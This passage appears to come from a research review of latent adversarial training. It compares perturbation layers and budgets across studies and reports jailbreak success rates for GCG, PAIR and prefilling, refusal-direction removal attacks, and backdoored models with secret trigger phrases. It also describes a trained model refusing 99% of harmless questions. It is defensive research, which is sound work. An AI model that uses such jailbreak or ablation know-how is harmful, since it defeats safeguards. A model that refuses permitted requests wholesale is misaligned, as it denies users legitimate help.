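Casper and colleagues perturbed the residual stream at layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. They also tried perturbing queries, keys and values, and found that perturbing the residual stream consistently gave better results. They give no numbers for this comparison, so we can't tell how large the gap was or whether the perturbation budgets were comparable.

In one layer of this model, a token's query, key and value have 12,288 entries between them, three times as many as its residual vector, so a shortage of values to perturb doesn't explain the gap. But changes to these vectors can affect the rest of the network only through that layer's attention output, while a δ in the residual stream also reaches the MLP and every later layer directly. A worse training result also doesn't necessarily mean the attack was weaker, because scrambling a model's attention might raise its loss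 a great deal without teaching it anything useful about jailbreaks.

Casper and colleagues clip perturbed values, but the limit may be loose for many neurons because their description suggests a single range for all of them. A few extreme values would then set the limit for every neuron. If the unperturbed values in a batch run from −3 to 3, a neuron whose value normally stays between −0.1 and 0.1 could move to 3 if the perturbation budget allowed it.

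In a 2026 forum post, Gautam, Shah and colleagues compared transformer components in a related method called consistency training. This method runs a model on a plain prompt and on the same prompt wrapped in adversarial text, then trains it to compute similar values in both cases. The change comes from real text instead of an injected adversarial δ, so the model trains only on states that text can produce.

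One method compares attention weights, another compares the values inside the MLP before its last matrix, and an older method compares the residual stream. Training with any of the three also reduced the differences that the other two measure, and the corrections they produced pointed in similar directions in the residual stream. Training on the output text produced a correction in an unrelated direction at the middle layers.

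This suggests that the choice of component may matter less than whether training uses internal values or outputs. But the MLP method updated only the attention weights. If the other two did the same, it would be less surprising that all three produced similar corrections.

### Why perturb only the prompt?

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt because the refusal and the harmful answer have nothing else in common. The refusal might have 20 tokens and the harmful answer 300, so a δ for the 250th answer token would have no matching position in the refusal. Even at the fifth answer token, the two texts usually contain different words, so the same δ would modify unrelated states. A δ with one vector for each prompt token can be used in both terms of the loss.

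Training then never perturbs the answer positions directly, which might leave the model open to prefilling, an attack that supplies the first words of the model's answer. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs. In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
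|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Attack success, PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack success, GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Attack success, many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Ordinary refusal training accounted for most of the improvement against prefilling, and the perturbations roughly halved the remaining attack success rate, from 13.5% to 6.8%. That difference is about two and a half times its standard error, which is decent evidence for three runs. Against PAIR, refusal training alone made the model slightly more vulnerable, so the perturbations made more of a difference there. They lowered the MMLU score by about 2.6 points.

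Sheshadri and colleagues also trained against an untargeted adversary, which pushes the model away from refusal but not towards a particular harmful answer. The resulting model kept more of its general ability than the one trained against a targeted adversary. It was about as robust against some attacks, but much less robust against prefilling and GCG.

Gautam and colleagues found that their attention and MLP methods gave no meaningful protection when they trained on prefilled answers. Text added after the prompt doesn't change the prompt's internal states, so training has no difference to remove there. In Sheshadri and colleagues' method, the adversary perturbs the prompt's internal states itself, and the loss covers the whole answer. Their results show that perturbations at prompt positions can help against an attack at answer positions if the training loss depends on what the model writes.

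Another result from Gautam and colleagues is consistent with this. Their MLP method did improve resistance to prefilling when they trained it on sycophancy, where added text in the prompt pushes the model to agree with a wrong answer. That text does change the prompt's states.

### Which layers?

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3 with perturbations to both the token embeddings and the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They report no version of this model trained with embedding perturbations alone, so their results don't show that deep layers are the right place for δ.

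Adversarial training that perturbed only the embeddings of Llama-2-7B-chat lowered attack success, as scored by one judge, from 27.7% to 4.3% for prefilling, from 17.7% to 3.0% for PAIR and from 16.8% to 1.9% for GCG. Perturbing four deeper layers as well gave the best average robustness, but the rates were already low, which left little room for improvement. There was more room under a second judge, which counted more answers as harmful and put attack success after embedding-only training at 14.6% for prefilling and 17.7% for PAIR.

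Their backdoor experiments are better evidence for perturbing inner layers. They used five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. The adversary perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 without knowing the phrase. A reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one of the models, the average score with the phrase present was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after the same training with perturbations. Without the phrase, the two trained versions scored almost the same (4.4 and 4.3). The experiments had no embedding-only condition, so they show that perturbing inner layers can help, but not that it works better than perturbing the embeddings.

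Casper and colleagues compared perturbing the embeddings with perturbing layer 4, and got mixed results. They first trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, and taught it to respond to eight secret keywords with nonsense. They then continued training on desirable text alone while applying one of the two perturbations, to see which made the model forget more. They ran this experiment on two datasets.

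On BeaverTails, a set of harmless and harmful answers, perturbing layer 4 worked better for making the model forget undesirable text, but perturbing the embeddings worked better for the keywords. On a dataset of preferred and rejected chat answers, perturbing layer 4 worked better for the keywords, and neither placement was better for undesirable text. The keywords were the same in both experiments, so the best placement seems to depend on the training data. Some settings even strengthened the model's response to the keywords.

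For these results, Casper and colleagues measured the model's loss on fixed texts and did not test jailbreaks. They also chose layer 4 by trying several layers and keeping one that did well. This gave inner perturbations several chances to succeed, while embedding perturbations could go in only one place.

Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed only the embeddings, which is the same as perturbing the residual stream entering the first block. They set ε separately for each prompt token, at 5% to 10% of the typical embedding length. Both training methods in the table use this placement. CAT adds a loss on ordinary conversations, while CAPO penalises large departures from the original model. Each attack success rate comes from 40 harmful requests.

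| Model | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, CAPO | PAIR, original | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 5% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 15% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 5% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 20% | 90% | 77.5% | 7.5% |

At least on Gemma, the protection came from the perturbations, since the same CAPO training without an adversary brought no gain. The loss also mattered a great deal. On Mistral, switching from CAT to CAPO while keeping the perturbation in the same place cut the PAIR attack's success rate by 70 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from indiscriminate refusal, since the CAPO model answered only about 64% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 100% for CAT. If two papers perturb different layers and get different results, the difference could easily come from their losses.

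Xhonneux and colleagues also found that models resistant to embedding attacks were resistant to GCG, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two losses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the correlation appears to cover only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with different settings. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of four.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) test depth most directly in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 unflattering statements, such as "I insult people", while an adversary pushed it to agree. The training data contained no harmful requests, yet the attack success rate on harmful requests fell to nearly zero.

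Among single layers, perturbing layers 8 to 16 reduced attack success most, while perturbing the embeddings or final layers was markedly less effective. Perturbing the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together reached a given attack success rate in fewer training steps than perturbing any single layer. The paper gives no numbers for these findings.

The perturbation budgets may explain why perturbing the embeddings worked well for Xhonneux and colleagues but poorly for Merzouk and colleagues, who normally set ε to 6 regardless of the layer. If they kept that value in the single-layer tests, δ was much larger relative to the vectors near the input than near the output, because the residual stream grows with depth. It could have overwhelmed the embeddings, leaving little of the prompt for the model to respond to, and been too small in the last layers to teach the model much. The middle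 layers might do best partly because an ε of 6 is a suitable size for their vectors.

Perturbing several layers may also work better partly because it allows a larger total perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues, who also found that several layers usually worked better than one, gave each layer its own ε, so perturbing four layers instead of one doubles the largest possible total length. Merzouk and colleagues found that raising ε lowered attack success, though with diminishing returns above 1. A fair test would scale ε to the length of the residual stream at each layer and compare one layer with several under the same limit on total length.

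The best layer may also depend on what the training is meant to change. To make a model forget hazardous knowledge, Sheshadri and colleagues combined perturbations with a method that rewrites the activations of one chosen layer. They got the best results by perturbing the activations just before that layer.

They also tried changing the shape of the budget, because activations vary more in some directions than in others. In an experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, they allowed larger perturbations in the directions in which activations for the original text and a generic rewrite of it varied most. The model forgot less than it did with the ordinary budget. When given summaries of the books, it scored 0.119 for familiarity with them, compared with 0.039 (lower is better). They also changed how they updated the weights, so the shape of the budget may not be the cause.

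### Removing a direction instead of searching

Some training methods skip the inner search for a perturbation. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction from the residual stream at every layer while training the model to refuse anyway. Because the direction moves as the weights change, ReFAT recomputes it every four training steps as the difference in mean activations between 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The perturbation therefore resembles a steering vector more than an optimised attack.

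The argument for this placement is based on how text attacks change a model's activations. Yu and colleagues measured how four kinds of jailbreak shifted the residual stream at the last token of the user's turn. The average shifts pointed away from refusal far more than expected by chance. When they reset the activations along the refusal direction to their usual level for harmful requests, all four attacks became much less effective.

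They also argue that removing the direction is close to the worst perturbation an adversary could find. To test this, they compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length. Directions from the last few layers reduced the model's preference for refusal more than nearly all the random vectors did. But this is a weak test, because in 4,096 dimensions the best of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with the most damaging direction. For small perturbations, a vector could therefore beat all 99 with only 5% of the largest possible effect.

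The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three judges. Yu and colleagues trained the other models themselves but used the latent adversarial training model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 65.0% |
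| Embedding perturbations (CAT) | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 63.8% |
| Refusal direction removed (ReFAT) | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 65.2% |

No placement is best against both text attacks. The differences on GCG are small enough to be chance, but ReFAT's advantage over latent adversarial training on PAIR is too large to be. ReFAT also needs less compute, with about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update, compared with 11 of each for the two methods that search for perturbations. Its large lead in the third column is less informative because it trains on almost the same perturbation that this test applies.

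Some GCG strings still bypassed ReFAT by pushing the model into another language or into slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the refusal direction from a wider range of prompts.

### Did the protection hold up?

Training protected the released Llama-3 model less in Yu and colleagues' test than in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests. It reduced GCG's success by 67% and PAIR's by 31% relative to the untrained model, compared with 95% and 63% in the original tests. The two teams used different requests and judges, so the attacks were not necessarily stronger the second time. But the later figures came from people who had not trained the model, and PAIR still succeeded on a fifth of the requests. Sheshadri and colleagues had also found successful prompts by hand, for instance by presenting a request as a history question.

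A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too many requests. Merzouk and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to Qwen3-8B and then tested it on 1,000 harmless questions about sensitive-sounding topics. The original model refused 53% of them and the model trained on personality statements refused 66%, but the model given latent adversarial training refused 99%. Most of its robustness could come from refusing anything that looks risky.

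Latent adversarial training doesn't always have this effect. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the released Llama-3 model complied with 98.0% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, slightly more than the original model's 97.2%. The two tests used different questions as well as different models, and Merzouk and colleagues chose questions that safety-trained models often refuse. Running both sets of questions on both models would help explain the difference.

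Success rates for individual attacks can also be misleading. After personality training, Mistral-7B complied with 33% of plain harmful requests but only 3% of those with GCG strings. An attacker can leave the string out, so the 3% doesn't measure how well the model resists someone who can choose between the two.

Where δ goes may also affect how a model represents refusal. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, 2025) used Casper and colleagues' code to train two versions of Llama-2-7B-chat, one with perturbations at the embeddings and the other at layer 4. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they recorded the difference in internal states within each pair, then measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along the two most important directions. They also removed each model's own refusal direction and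 counted how often it still refused 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Variation in top two directions | Still refused after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 20.4% |
| Embedding perturbations | 49% | 38.1% |
| Layer 4 perturbations | 74% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues had expected training at layer 4 to spread refusal over more directions, making it harder to remove, but refusal became more concentrated. Removing the direction they extracted from that model was also the most effective in all three models. They conclude that latent adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to having its own refusal direction removed. The 3.5-point gap from the original model is too small to support this, since it could be chance with 520 requests. The advantage of embedding training is much clearer, though it comes from one training run of each kind.

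Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama-3-8B, where removing the refusal direction succeeded on 36.5% of requests after embedding training and 45.0% after latent adversarial training. On Mistral-7B, however, embedding training gave little protection against this attack, which succeeded on 67.2% of requests, compared with 70.0% after ordinary refusal training. Developers who plan to release a model's weights therefore can't assume that training with internal perturbations will protect the model from someone who edits its internal states.
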